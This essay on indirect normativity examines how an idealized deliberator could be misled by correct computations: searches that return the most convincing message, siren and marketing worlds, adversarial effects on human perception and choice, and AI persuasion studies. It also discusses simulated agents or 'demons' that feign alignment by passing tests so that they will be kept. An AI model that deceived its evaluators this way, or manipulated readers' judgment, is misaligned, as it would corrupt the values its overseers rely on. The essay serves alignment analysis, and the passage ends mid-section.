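# How an Idealized Deliberator Could Be Manipulated by the Results of Its Own Computations

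## What is an idealized deliberator, and why give it powerful computers?

An idealized deliberator is an imaginary person whose conclusions define what an artificial intelligence should value. The AI's designer describes this person in a favorable hypothetical setting with plenty of time, and gives the AI the goal of serving whatever the person would conclude there. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), calls the general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

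An idealized deliberator is appealing because people disagree about what matters, and nobody can state even their own values precisely enough to program them. Someone with centuries to think might do better. A related philosophical view, which *On the limits of idealized values* calls idealizing subjectivism, holds that what you should value depends on what an idealized version of you would value. That essay raises the worry that the view is circular, indeterminate and passive, and this worry would remain even if every step of the reflection went smoothly. A more mechanical problem appears once someone specifies the setting in detail and puts computers in it. The deliberator will read what the computers return, and some of it could mislead the deliberator or take over its thinking, even if every program runs exactly as written.

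### Christiano's 2012 construction

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, worked out a detailed version of this idea while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) thought it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, though he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

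The construction has three parts. The first, H, is a mathematical model of one particular person, a function that takes what the person sees and gives what the person does next. According to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, the designer collects high-resolution data about a real human and defines H as the simplest system that matches the data. (Whether that search would actually find a model of the person is a separate difficulty.) The second part, T, is an idealized computing environment. It is also only a mathematical object, a rule that determines what appears on the screen for anything H types. Christiano has said that T could be the textbook definition of a Turing machine or a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.

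H and T then take turns. H types a program, T determines its output, and H reads the output and types something else. H may write programs that contain other minds and hand most of the work to them. At some point the process outputs a single number, U. The real AI, which acts in our world, has the goal of making U as large as possible. It is the outer AI because the deliberator exists only inside the definition of the real AI's goal.

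This last step looks odd because U is a fixed mathematical expression that doesn't take the state of the world as an input, so it is unclear how anyone's actions could raise it. But the deliberator can finish by writing a program that models the outer AI and its surroundings and outputs a high number when the modeled AI behaves well. An outer AI that treats its own choice and its model's choice as the same then has a reason to behave well. Christiano liked how much this lets the deliberator influence the outer AI. For instance, the deliberator could reward the outer AI for replacing itself with a different kind of agent.

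An early critic warned that the same link could be dangerous. If the deliberator thinks about the outer AI in enough detail, the outer AI's likely behavior can influence its decision, and the deliberator might choose a definition that is merely easy to maximize. The reply was that the deliberator should take no input from the outer AI and should not run a copy of it until the deliberator understands how to do so safely. That seems right, but it makes the scheme's safety depend on the deliberator's judgment about what to run.

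### Reasoning about a number nobody computes

The outer AI does not have to run any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of the proposal, compares U to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which takes one line to define but which no one will ever compute exactly. A mathematician can still say a good deal about that number and estimate it closely. Similarly, an outer AI could start on weak hardware, with no hope of computing U, and still be confident that torturing people would lower U.

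A critic questioned how far this confidence extends. Suppose the designer gave the AI only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short string computed from it, and changed the definition of H to begin with a brute-force search for the original data. U would be the same number as before. Humans could still say that torture is probably bad according to U, because they know where the data came from, but an AI working only from the formal definition could not. So it isn't safe to assume that the AI can draw every inference about U that people can. Christiano answered that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or ask people. The critic replied that the AI would first need a usable model of a human being, which it might not have early on.

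Christiano later gave this worry some weight. He said that an AI capable of acquiring power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. A lesser concern was that the people it describes might reach bad conclusions because their circumstances are so unlike ours. His later formulation relies on predictions about people who live in the real world under their AI's protection. In another proposal, the insulated goal-program, the AI, by contrast, actually runs the program, and its author accepts that the AI would probably turn the physical world into computing hardware to do so.

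Keeping the process hypothetical does little to prevent manipulation. If reading a certain output would corrupt the deliberator's values, those corrupted values determine U. An outer AI that reasons well about U will discover this and serve the corrupted values. A weaker one that knows only that the deliberator started out as a decent person might do less harm.

### What sort of computer

A program is a finite list of instructions. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of something that follows such a list. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A Turing machine can calculate anything an ordinary computer can. Real computers differ mainly in having limited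 memory and time.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can do this in one step. It could settle open problems in mathematics such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It is easy to write a program that checks the even numbers in order and stops at the first exception. The conjecture is true exactly when this program never halts, which the oracle could determine.

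A hypercomputer is an idealized machine with no limit on time or memory. Stronger versions can also answer questions that no ordinary computer can, as a halting oracle does. Christiano's T is the weaker kind, so if the deliberator accidentally starts an endless loop, the terminal hangs and the process never produces a value. A time limit would prevent this, but Christiano ultimately wanted the deliberator to be able to run programs however much computation they need. One reader suggested building a halting oracle into T, which would make U harder to reason about, but perhaps not much harder than it already is.

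Any program or question that the deliberator submits to such a machine is a query.

### What the deliberator would do with it

A person thinking about ethics needs these resources partly because the scheme would be horrible without them. One reader asked Christiano to suppose that the reader had kidnapped him, put him in a box and told him to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question. The reader thought Christiano might well grow resentful, might suffer from some mental illness after the first ten years, and might give the wrong answer out of spite. A faithful model of Christiano's brain would react in the same way.

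Christiano's response was that the computing power changes the situation. He thought a deliberator would, early on, build an extremely pleasant environment to work in and create a community to work with. Its members could be emulations of the deliberator or of others (running software models of particular people's minds), or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The community could then run more exotic simulations, including ones of the sorts of minds that humans might eventually turn themselves into.

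The computers are meant to provide company and expertise as well as arithmetic. The more they provide, the more the final answer depends on the results of computations, and most objections concern this dependence. Starting alone, the first person has to create working emulations of other people, organize them into a productive society and keep everyone's values from drifting. One critic thought this far too hard for anyone. Small early choices about the environment could change later ones. The person would also face the temptation to create attractive companions and put off the work forever. A brute-force search for a simulated Earth would pass through worlds full of suffering, which a moral person might refuse to create or look at.

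Christiano pointed out that the deliberator's values could change without a bad actor. Someone who wakes up beside an apparently infinite computer will soon work out that the situation is hypothetical, and may then revise their view of how much hypothetical people matter.

### An oracle for one's own considered judgment

Christiano's second design gets its power by repeating the person's own thinking. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines being given a question and a few days to write an answer, each a file of at most one gigabyte. He may program, run experiments or talk to friends. He may also put any other question to a function J, which answers immediately. J is meant to return what he would have written if he had been given that question instead, with the same few days and the same access to J.

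This sounds circular, but it can be made precise using fixed points. R[J] is the function that describes how he answers each question when he can consult J as an oracle. J reflects his considered judgment if J = R[J], meaning that further reflection with J's help changes none of the answers. There are only finitely many files of a gigabyte or less, and a randomized J assigns each question a probability distribution over answers. If small changes in those probabilities cause only small changes in what he writes, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one J satisfies J = R[J].

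To find out whether White wins from some chess position, he lists White's possible moves and asks J about the position after each one. To answer those questions, he does the same for Black, and so on down to checkmate, where he can see the answer directly. If J is right about the later positions, R[J] is right about the earlier one. He can also handle long computations that fit in a gigabyte of memory, by advancing them one step and asking J for the result of the rest. He can search exhaustively by splitting the candidates into two groups, asking J for the best of each, and comparing the two. He then only needs to reliably tell which of two plans is better to find the best one.

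The theorem does not guarantee that the fixed point is unique or good. Chess positions can repeat, for example, so a careless chain of questions about them can loop back on itself, and any answer is then consistent. The page also describes a "virus" V, an answer that leads the deliberator who reads it to give V as his own answer to the question he is working on. If V works on every question, then a J that always returns V is a fixed point. Christiano thinks such a complete takeover is unlikely, because some questions are easy enough to answer without help and perhaps no text has this power over a person. But he finds it increasingly plausible that surprising, adversarial effects could spread through part of the network, especially where there are brute-force searches or circular questions.

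J is closer to something one could build than T is. Given a very good predictor, Christiano would have it guess his answers 99% of the time and would answer the remaining 1% himself, adding the results to its record. His first version trained the predictor on random questions, which are nearly all gibberish, so it could have been wrong about every meaningful question without lowering its score. The human would also have trouble, because a person who flips 100,000 coins and finds that they spell out a sensible question about scientific method will suspect something fishy. Arbital's revised version draws the training questions from the kind that J has to answer.

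### The question-answer counterfactual interval

Tamsin Leake's design, the question-answer counterfactual interval or QACI, starts from an actual event. A person at a computer receives a file of about a gigabyte, with contents distinctive enough to identify it, and some time later writes an answer file. Leake and Persson, working at the alignment organization Orthogonal, wrote out a formal definition of what that person would have answered had the file held something else. It goes roughly like this:

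1. Find the original file within a mathematical description of the universe. A pair of programs does this, one that splits a state of the world into the file and everything else, and one that puts the two back together.
2. Use the second program to swap in a different question of the same length. The first such question might read "return a good scoring of actions", padded out with zeros.
3. Follow the altered world forward and find the person's answer. A signature, calculated from the answer and the question together, ties it to that question.
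4. Evaluate the answer as a piece of mathematics. The result has to be a function that gives each action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1.

The AI does not know exactly which universe it is in or where the file is in that universe, so the definition combines the scores from many hypotheses, weighting each by its plausibility. The AI then looks for an action that scores well.

A person can't settle the nature of the good in one interval, but because the answer is mathematics, it can contain an instruction to run the interval again with a new question and return the result. The person can leave notes for another run of the same interval, start several runs at once, or specify a different process of reflection. Leake likes that the core of the scheme contains no AI. Someone before the industrial revolution could have understood it as a way to send messages to one's past self.

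The computing power is used in the fourth step, where the person may write down any expression the formal language allows and the definition supplies its value. This can't be entirely unrestricted. One critic pointed out that, by Alfred Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth, a formal language of this strength cannot define the evaluation of its own expressions. If it could, the person might answer with "one minus whatever this process returns", and no value would fit. A hierarchy of languages, each able to evaluate only those below it, would probably avoid the paradox, but it would produce many versions of QACI instead of the intended one. Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details, but they assumed a suitable hash function for the signatures without constructing one. Leake has also discussed a simpler successor that would locate the user as whatever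 is interacting with the AI's computer.

### Somebody has to read the output

In all three designs, a human reads the results of computations. Christiano's H reads the terminal, and the person consulting J reads files of up to a gigabyte. In QACI, mathematics written during one run of the interval can generate the entire text read in the next. The definitions guarantee that these outputs are what the program or formula really yields, but they don't guarantee anything about how the outputs affect a person who reads them.

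A harmful message is an output that, when read, leads the deliberator to a conclusion it would reject if it understood how the message led it there. The virus V is an extreme example, and a persuasive but false argument is a mild one. The deliberator can't avoid the risk by reading nothing, because then the computers couldn't contribute to its conclusions. It also can't count on someone outside to notice that its thinking has gone wrong, because the outer AI's job is to serve whatever it concludes.

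## How can a correct computation mislead the person who asked for it?

Suppose the deliberator asks its computer to go through every possible essay about ethics and return the one it would find most convincing. The program uses a model of the deliberator to rate each essay, then prints the one with the highest rating. The ratings measure how convincing the essays are, not whether they are true. If an essay that exploits a weakness in the deliberator's reasoning would convince it more thoroughly than any sound essay could, then that essay is the correct output.

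Some queries don't have this problem. If the deliberator asks for a number that divides a larger number evenly, any result that passes the test is a divisor, however long the search. The problem appears when the test is the deliberator's approval and that approval only roughly tracks what the deliberator wants. Nobody knows of a similarly conclusive test for an ethical theory, so many of the most important queries will have this problem.

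### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes this danger in Christiano's construction. He starts with an evil AI that has very little freedom. People ask it to design future worlds and show them each one with a plan for creating it. If they approve of a world, the plan will bring about exactly that world. The AI has to do all of this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of which worlds to show.

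It would choose a siren world, which looks irresistibly attractive to the people inspecting it but is full of suffering that they will never find. Armstrong describes how he might fall for one himself. At first the world looks complicated, wrong and scary, but hints at something more. As he looks further, he sees patterns that seem to confirm ideas about a worthwhile life that he had never managed to put into words. Whenever he has a doubt, he soon discovers something that resolves it. He could go on like this for years, feeling that he was becoming wiser.

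This could work because a future universe is enormous and any inspection would cover little of it. Armstrong uses the term "inspection criteria" for everything the inspectors bring to the task: their values, where they would think to look, the statistics they would calculate and the tricks they would use to find out what is really going on. Unless these criteria completely solve the problem of what is valuable, the universe will have room for terrible things that the inspectors miss.

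He then argues that no AI is needed to design the siren world. If an AI could design it, it is already one of the possible worlds, and a search through all of them will find it. Similarly, if some text file of a gigabyte or less would mislead the deliberator, a program that goes through every file up to that size will eventually reach it.

Good worlds may be much more common than siren worlds, which need both the suffering and some machinery for hiding it, but Armstrong describes another danger, which he calls a marketing world. A marketing world is the one that does best on the inspection. Nobody has hidden anything evil in it, but it may be terrible in every way that the inspection doesn't measure. He asks us to imagine two superintelligent rulers. One governs happy people and mostly leaves them alone. The other controls a population of puppets and can make them do anything or appear to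 feel anything. If both rulers know how an outside observer will rate their worlds, the ruler with the puppets can get the higher rating, because people who are actually happy don't spend their days showing it to a possible observer.

Adding more layers of inspection doesn't change this. If the inspectors use a summary to filter the worlds, then run an automated check, then look briefly at the winner, the search will find whatever passes the summary, passes the check and charms the inspectors. This is a case of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. (Checking is harder still if the result is an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw nobody can locate.)

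### What searching does to a small risk

Searching for the most convincing message can greatly increase the risk of reading a harmful one, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose one message in 2^40, or about one in a trillion, is harmful. If the deliberator reads 1,000 messages chosen at random, the chance that any of them is harmful is about one in a billion. Now suppose the deliberator has a program search 2^50 messages and return the most convincing one. About 1,000 of these messages are harmful. If the harmful ones are also the most convincing, the top result is almost certainly harmful, even though the deliberator reads only one message.

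If the program draws N messages at random, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − 2^−40)^N. As long as harmful messages always outrank the others, this is also the chance that the top result is harmful:

| Messages searched | Expected number of harmful ones | Chance that the top result is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 2^30 (about a billion) | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 2^40 (about a trillion) | 1 | 63% |
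| 2^43 | 8 | 99.97% |
| 2^50 | 1,024 | practically 100% |

A search over 2^50 candidates is small by the deliberator's standards. There are 2^50 different 50-bit files, each equivalent to about six characters of text, while a page of 3,000 characters has around 2^24,000 possible versions. Someone using Christiano's function J to search by repeated halving could get through 2^50 messages with just fifty levels of comparison. A harmful message would have to win fifty times, and each time the person would seem to be making an ordinary judgment about which of two texts is better.

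The search can return a harmful message even if few of them are that convincing. Suppose that only one in a thousand harmful messages beats all the harmless ones. The search over 2^50 would still have about a 64% chance of returning one, and a search eight times larger would be nearly certain to. If such messages were a thousand times rarer, the search would have to be a thousand times larger to have the same chance of finding one, and a hypercomputer could easily run it.

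Selection can also happen gradually. An adviser program could draft eight plausible replies at each point in a conversation and show the deliberator the one that the deliberator would rate highest. No reply would look strange, but after fourteen replies the program would have picked one of 8^14, or 2^42, possible paths. Because it chooses one reply at a time, that path isn't necessarily the most convincing one. A participant in an online discussion about AI manipulation described an attack like this, in which every message is something a person might naturally say, but the errors build up because the attacker always picks messages that push in the same direction.

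A search can find rare weaknesses that chance would almost never expose. An engineer can reasonably ignore a one in a trillion weakness to wind because wind isn't aimed at a bridge's weakest point. The deliberator can likewise ignore a one in a trillion harmful message if it reads messages at random, but not if it asks a computer for the most convincing one. If it read a million random messages safely, it would learn that harmful messages are rare, but the top result of a search could still be harmful.

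### Would the highest-rated result really be bad?

The table assumes that harmful messages rank near the top. If being harmful had nothing to do with being convincing, the top result would have only a 2^−40 chance of being harmful, no matter how many messages the program searched. A commenter on Armstrong's essay objected to this step. Let A be how much we would truly prefer each possible world, and let B be the best approximation to A that we can specify. The highest point of B is probably not the highest point of A, but it need not be a low point of A. If B is our best estimate, the world with the highest B still seems like our best choice, and a random world that meets some lower standard should be worse on average.

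Armstrong replied that pushing one thing to its limit uses up resources that could have gone to other things. For example, the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Another commenter thought Armstrong underestimated how closely the things people value are connected. A car designed for speed and efficiency will be aerodynamic even if nobody specifies its shape. Similarly, a society with a very low rate of abortion would probably also have fewer unwanted pregnancies and less poverty. Armstrong said you might instead get a society where nobody conceives, or one with no people. The commenter answered that we could specify a low rate of abortion in a free society where birth control is available to everyone. They never reached agreement.

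In a simple model, the disagreement depends on whether errors can be much larger than differences in quality. Suppose a candidate's rating is its true quality plus an independent error. If quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread, then on average half of a high-rated candidate's advantage is real quality. Searching more then gives better results, so the objection is right in this case. But if errors are occasionally enormous while quality never is, the candidates at the very top got there because of enormous errors, and their quality is about average. The average file is gibberish, so even an average result would be bad for the deliberator. The result could be worse than average if the features that produce the error also do damage.

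Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether texts can take over a reader's judgment. There is presumably a limit to how insightful an essay can be, but if something like Christiano's virus V exists, the deliberator will rate it as highly as it can rate anything. The point about cars also seems weaker for messages. The good qualities of a real car or society tend to come together because the car has to push through air and the society has to consist of people, whereas a description of a car doesn't have to be aerodynamic.

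Another person objected that nobody has the computing power to simulate even one universe, let alone search through many, so he didn't see how a siren world could seduce him. Armstrong thought that Christiano's write-up raised the issue anyway, and that people might someday ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a decision, then approve or reject the decision after a quick look. A deliberator with a hypercomputer would have enough computing power. The same person suggested that siren worlds are just an example of overfitting, which happens when a statistical model matches the random noise in its data. Armstrong agreed that the ideas are similar, but said that the search for a good world matches the wrong target, our approval, rather than noise.

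A more worrying comment was that bad worlds might not be rare. Many possible futures contain an AI whose builders got its goals almost right, and these futures could closely resemble siren or marketing worlds. If so, a figure like one in 2^40 would be much too optimistic, and picking a world at random from those that look acceptable wouldn't be safe.

This matters because Armstrong himself suggested picking at random. He recommended searching less, reasoning that siren and marketing worlds win because they score extremely high, but that merely acceptable worlds greatly outnumber them. In the discussion, he gave an example where one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. If you draw 10^102 worlds at random and take the best, you can expect about 100 acceptable ones to choose from, and the chance of meeting a siren or marketing world is about one in 10^18.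 Someone suggested taking the first acceptable world instead, and he agreed that this was better.

He also suggested choosing only among the outcomes of 25 important yes-or-no decisions. This gives 2^25 worlds, or about 33 million, which is probably too few to include a marketing world. They are also more likely than random worlds to include a good one, because people already have reason to care about these decisions. But this fails if one of the decisions is whether to switch on an AI that is trying to do well on the inspection.

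Another commenter was horrified by the approach, which seemed to mean knowing that you are doing the wrong thing and deciding to do it less effectively. Years later, Armstrong largely agreed that carefully modeling our uncertainty about our own values could deal with much of the problem, though he thought some pressure against optimization might still be useful. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the best few percent of options, are a more formal version of the same idea.

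### Searching for flaws in human perception and choice

So far the argument has only assumed that human judgment has weaknesses a search could find. No human can rate 2^50 messages to test this directly, so researchers have instead searched for inputs that fool a computer model and then shown these inputs to people.

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns probabilities to labels such as "elephant" and "clock". Starting from a photograph of an elephant, a program can make tiny changes to the pixels, each chosen to raise the probability of "clock". The result is an adversarial image. People still see an elephant, perhaps with some noise, but the network labels it a clock. Random noise of the same strength rarely exposes this weakness, but a search finds it easily.

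People have something like this weakness, but to a much smaller degree. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used a group of neural networks to make adversarial images. In the first experiment, 38 people saw images briefly and chose between two labels. As a control, the researchers turned the same pixel changes upside down, which mostly removes their effect on the networks. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial images. But the changes were fairly large and might just have covered up important parts of the picture.

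Three further experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants, used smaller changes and set no time limit. Each participant saw two nearly identical versions of a picture and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat. Often the picture showed something else entirely. People chose the version that the networks scored as more catlike about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than they would have by chance. Larger changes had a bigger effect.

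This bias is small, and the experimenters had to ask an odd question to find it. Someone who could just say what was in the picture would nearly always be right. Still, it is interesting that people slightly shared weaknesses the researchers had looked for only in neural networks.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020), however, found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that agreement varied a lot between people and between images. Some of the agreement seemed to come from educated guessing based on superficial features like color. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled for how they chose the images and which labels they offered. The later result from Veerabadran and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they used subtler changes to natural photographs and compared closely matched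 versions of the same picture. Together the two papers suggest that people do share the networks' weakness, but only slightly.

A search against a model of human choices has had a larger effect. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a game in which people repeatedly choose between a left and a right square. After each choice, a smiley or sad face shows whether they have won a reward. Before each turn, a computer adversary decides which squares would give a reward, with the aim of getting people to prefer one square, the target. It can't simply reward the target more often, because it has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game.

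The researchers trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using data from 484 people who had played without an optimized adversary. They then trained the adversary by letting it play against this network many times, and tested it on 157 new people. These people chose the target 70% of the time, although both squares offered the same number of rewards. The adversary influenced their choices by timing the rewards. It tended to assign rewards to the target when the player was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw most of the other square's rewards.

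Each smiley or sad face correctly reported whether the chosen square had a reward, and the adversary misled people only through what they saw and when. A deliberator that reads only true statements could be misled in the same way if a program selects which ones it reads. The approach also worked in two other tasks, one about holding back a response and one about exchanging money with a partner. In the money task, the researchers trained one version to produce fair outcomes, so the technique isn't only useful for doing harm.

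The adversary did better against the network it had trained on, which chose the target 76% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because the people who provided the training data came from a different population. A program that had the exact function H would not lose any effectiveness this way, because H is the deliberator. But the players had no information except the faces and no reason to think hard about what was happening, and they still chose the other square 30% of the time. Making a careful person believe a false moral theory would be much harder.

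### Persuasion in conversation

Reading arguments is closer to what the deliberator would do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

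To give the humans a chance against AI, the researchers ran an online persuasion tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policy positions, paid them to prepare for about eight hours, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

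| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the unrelated chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in the tournament (87) | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

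The improvement after coaching was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human was estimated to be more persuasive than the AI. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been that it could say more. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second to produce, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the groups of humans and AIs, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

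Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A search for the most convincing message could exploit this weakness. If a reader is more convinced by forty claims than by ten, whether or not the claims are true, a program that can fill a gigabyte with claims could be very convincing even if many of them are false. One possible response is to have each copy of the deliberator read very little, as in proposals for security amplification, which aim to make harmful messages harder to find.

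However, the researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, a strategy that had worked well in earlier research, so the systems weren't searching for the most persuasive message. A person who changes their mind after hearing 37 claims about a policy, most of which might be true, hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The experiments didn't measure how many participants would have rejected their new opinions if they had understood what had changed their minds.

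In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They talked to either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by 6.6 pence. So the AI could influence what people did as well as what they said, although the stakes were very low.

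Most of these effects didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after their conversations. For this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This is somewhat reassuring about a deliberator that takes its time. But a temporary effect could still do permanent damage if the deliberator outputs the final number U before the effect wears off, or uses its new opinion to decide what to read next.

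The deliberator's program could tailor its messages to one person, which might make them much more persuasive. Research on tailoring is inconclusive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts two results. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI-written messages were significantly more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile, while Hackenburg's group found in 2025 that personalization made only a small difference. Neither result is much evidence about a program that contains a complete model of its reader. A psychological profile is a brief description, whereas a program with a complete model could test every message on that model before showing one to the deliberator.

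### A reader who knows about the danger

Nobody has tested someone who knows that the message in front of them may be the most misleading of 2^50 and who can spend years examining it. In the conversation experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 points among people who knew less, so knowledge seems to have helped a little, at least in a conversation lasting 14 minutes. Nobody has tested an unlimited search either, so we can't infer from the modest effects in these experiments how powerful the best message could be.

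A deliberator that has heard of siren worlds could avoid asking for the most convincing essay. In another online discussion, a defender of indirect normativity made a general version of this argument. The defender argued that the idealized people can develop their own theory of what might go wrong, isolate parts of the process and study them from outside, and that any failure we can predict now won't happen because they can predict it too. The critic answered that he had come up with some of these problems himself and wasn't confident that other people in the same position would do so, or do so in time. They might realize what was wrong only after they had changed themselves. Including many different people would make it more likely that somebody notices, but then the process could fail because of how they treat each other.

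It also isn't obvious what the person should look for. One commenter thought that someone with a fully self-consistent morality could escape a siren world. The reply was that people are very vulnerable to certain kinds of seduction and trickery, and that the hard part is defining which changes of mind are legitimate. The person exploring Armstrong's siren world feels that they are finally coming to understand their own values, and successful reflection would feel the same way.

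A warning only helps if the deliberator recognizes which queries are dangerous. "Find the essay that I would find most convincing" is easy to recognize. "Find the best theory of ethics" sounds much more sensible, but it is the same query if the program picks a theory by predicting how the deliberator would rate each one.

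## What if the computation contains agents with aims of their own?

Suppose the deliberator asks what an engineer would do if given a certain contract, or which of two policies would leave people happier in a century. Unlike a request for the most convincing essay, these queries don't select for anything that would impress the deliberator. But a program may have to model people to answer them, and a good enough model of a person has that person's aims. A simulated agent is a goal-directed process like this inside a computation the deliberator runs. It may have its own reasons to influence what the deliberator reads.

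*Computation hazards* (Altair, 2012) was posted on the discussion site LessWrong less than two months after Christiano published his construction in April 2012, and it collected what people there had said about such dangers. It defines a computation hazard as a large negative consequence that could come merely from doing a vast amount of computation. Some of these hazards are moral. For example, a program that predicts people very accurately might create millions of conscious people, make them suffer, and delete them once it has its prediction. That would be terrible even if the deliberator never read the output. Other hazards come from agents that could influence whoever reads the output.

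### How the agents get there

Altair's post separates agents, which choose actions for their consequences, from predictors, which predict what comes next from data, and oracles, which answer questions. Predictors and oracles may simulate agents, even though they seem safer because they don't appear to have aims of their own. The easiest way to predict what the engineer will do may be to simulate the inner workings of his mind. An oracle might simulate agents far more capable than itself, either because the real world contains some or because studying them helps it answer questions.

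Christiano's deliberator would create many agents on purpose, since it is supposed to find its colleagues among emulations and in simulated worlds like Earth. But if it simulated the twenty-first century to recruit a dozen philosophers, the simulation would also contain everyone else, along with that century's governments, companies and AI systems.

Agents can also turn up in a search through programs. The person who proposed the insulated goal-program, in which the AI actually runs its goal as a program, listed software that one might build it from, including uploaded people, rough neural-network substitutes for people called "elves", virtual workplaces, a simulation of Earth, and searches for programs that meet some criterion. The proposer warned that such a search can find "demons", which are programs with dangerous aims of their own. Anyone who uses the results would have to sanitize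 them fully or skip the demonic programs in the first place. In one naive plan, elves would forever inspect worlds found by a search and keep the ones that looked good. The proposer thought this plan could be quite vulnerable to worlds full of demons.

A search for something useful could find an agent. Suppose the deliberator has already settled 1,000 yes-or-no moral questions and searches for a program of at most 500 bits that answers them all correctly. A program that guesses has one chance in 2^1000 of passing, and 500 bits is too short to store an arbitrary list of 1,000 answers. So, barring luck, a program that passes is doing something systematic. It might calculate the answers from a compact theory of human morality. Or it might contain a reasoner that wants something unrelated, has worked out that somebody is testing it, and answers correctly so that the deliberator will keep it.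 Both programs get a perfect score, and their answers may differ only once the deliberator asks the unsettled questions it wanted the program for.

Nobody knows how common the second sort of program is. One reason to expect it is that a reasoner with almost any aim could pass the test, as long as passing helps it achieve that aim. Solving hard problems may also require planning toward goals, in which case many capable programs will contain something that plans. On the other hand, a program that calculates the answers directly doesn't need an additional aim or any theory about who is testing it, so it might well be shorter. A search that returns the shortest successful program could then find the harmless one. (Hypotheses in a universal prior raise the same question in a more exact form.)

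### Whether this needs an impossible amount of computing

One commenter thought that most of these worries came from not appreciating how large the numbers are. Altair's post imagined testing a supercomputer by having it try every possible strategy for chess or Go. If the rules of a game can express any computation, such a test would eventually simulate every algorithm, including ones that amount to people. The commenter, who had written game-playing programs, answered that this requires a board that can grow without limit. The commenter considered any machine that fits on a standard board trivial, and less dangerous than electrical noise in an 8-bit chip that controls industrial equipment.

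The objection also applies to running all programs in order of size. Some small programs run for an extremely long time before they stop, and the longest running time grows faster with program size than any computable function. The commenter thought that a brute-force run through Turing machines might get to those with five or six internal states, but could never finish them and move on to those with seven. Even turning the whole galaxy into computers probably wouldn't provide 10^1000 steps. Altair agreed that running most algorithms isn't realistic, and said this category was there mostly for philosophical interest and completeness.

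This is a good reason not to worry that a physical computer will stumble on a dangerous agent by running everything. It doesn't help the deliberator much, because a hypercomputer can run 10^1000 steps as easily as ten. The commenter also suspected that any dangerous programs would be small ones with very long running times. A practical search would avoid these because they take too long, but a deliberator with unlimited time wouldn't have that reason to avoid them.

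The deliberator also doesn't have to run every program to meet an agent. The commenter allowed that a program that deliberately selects algorithms likely to be sentient would be a different matter, and a deliberator looking for wise colleagues would be doing roughly that.

### How an agent could work out who is reading

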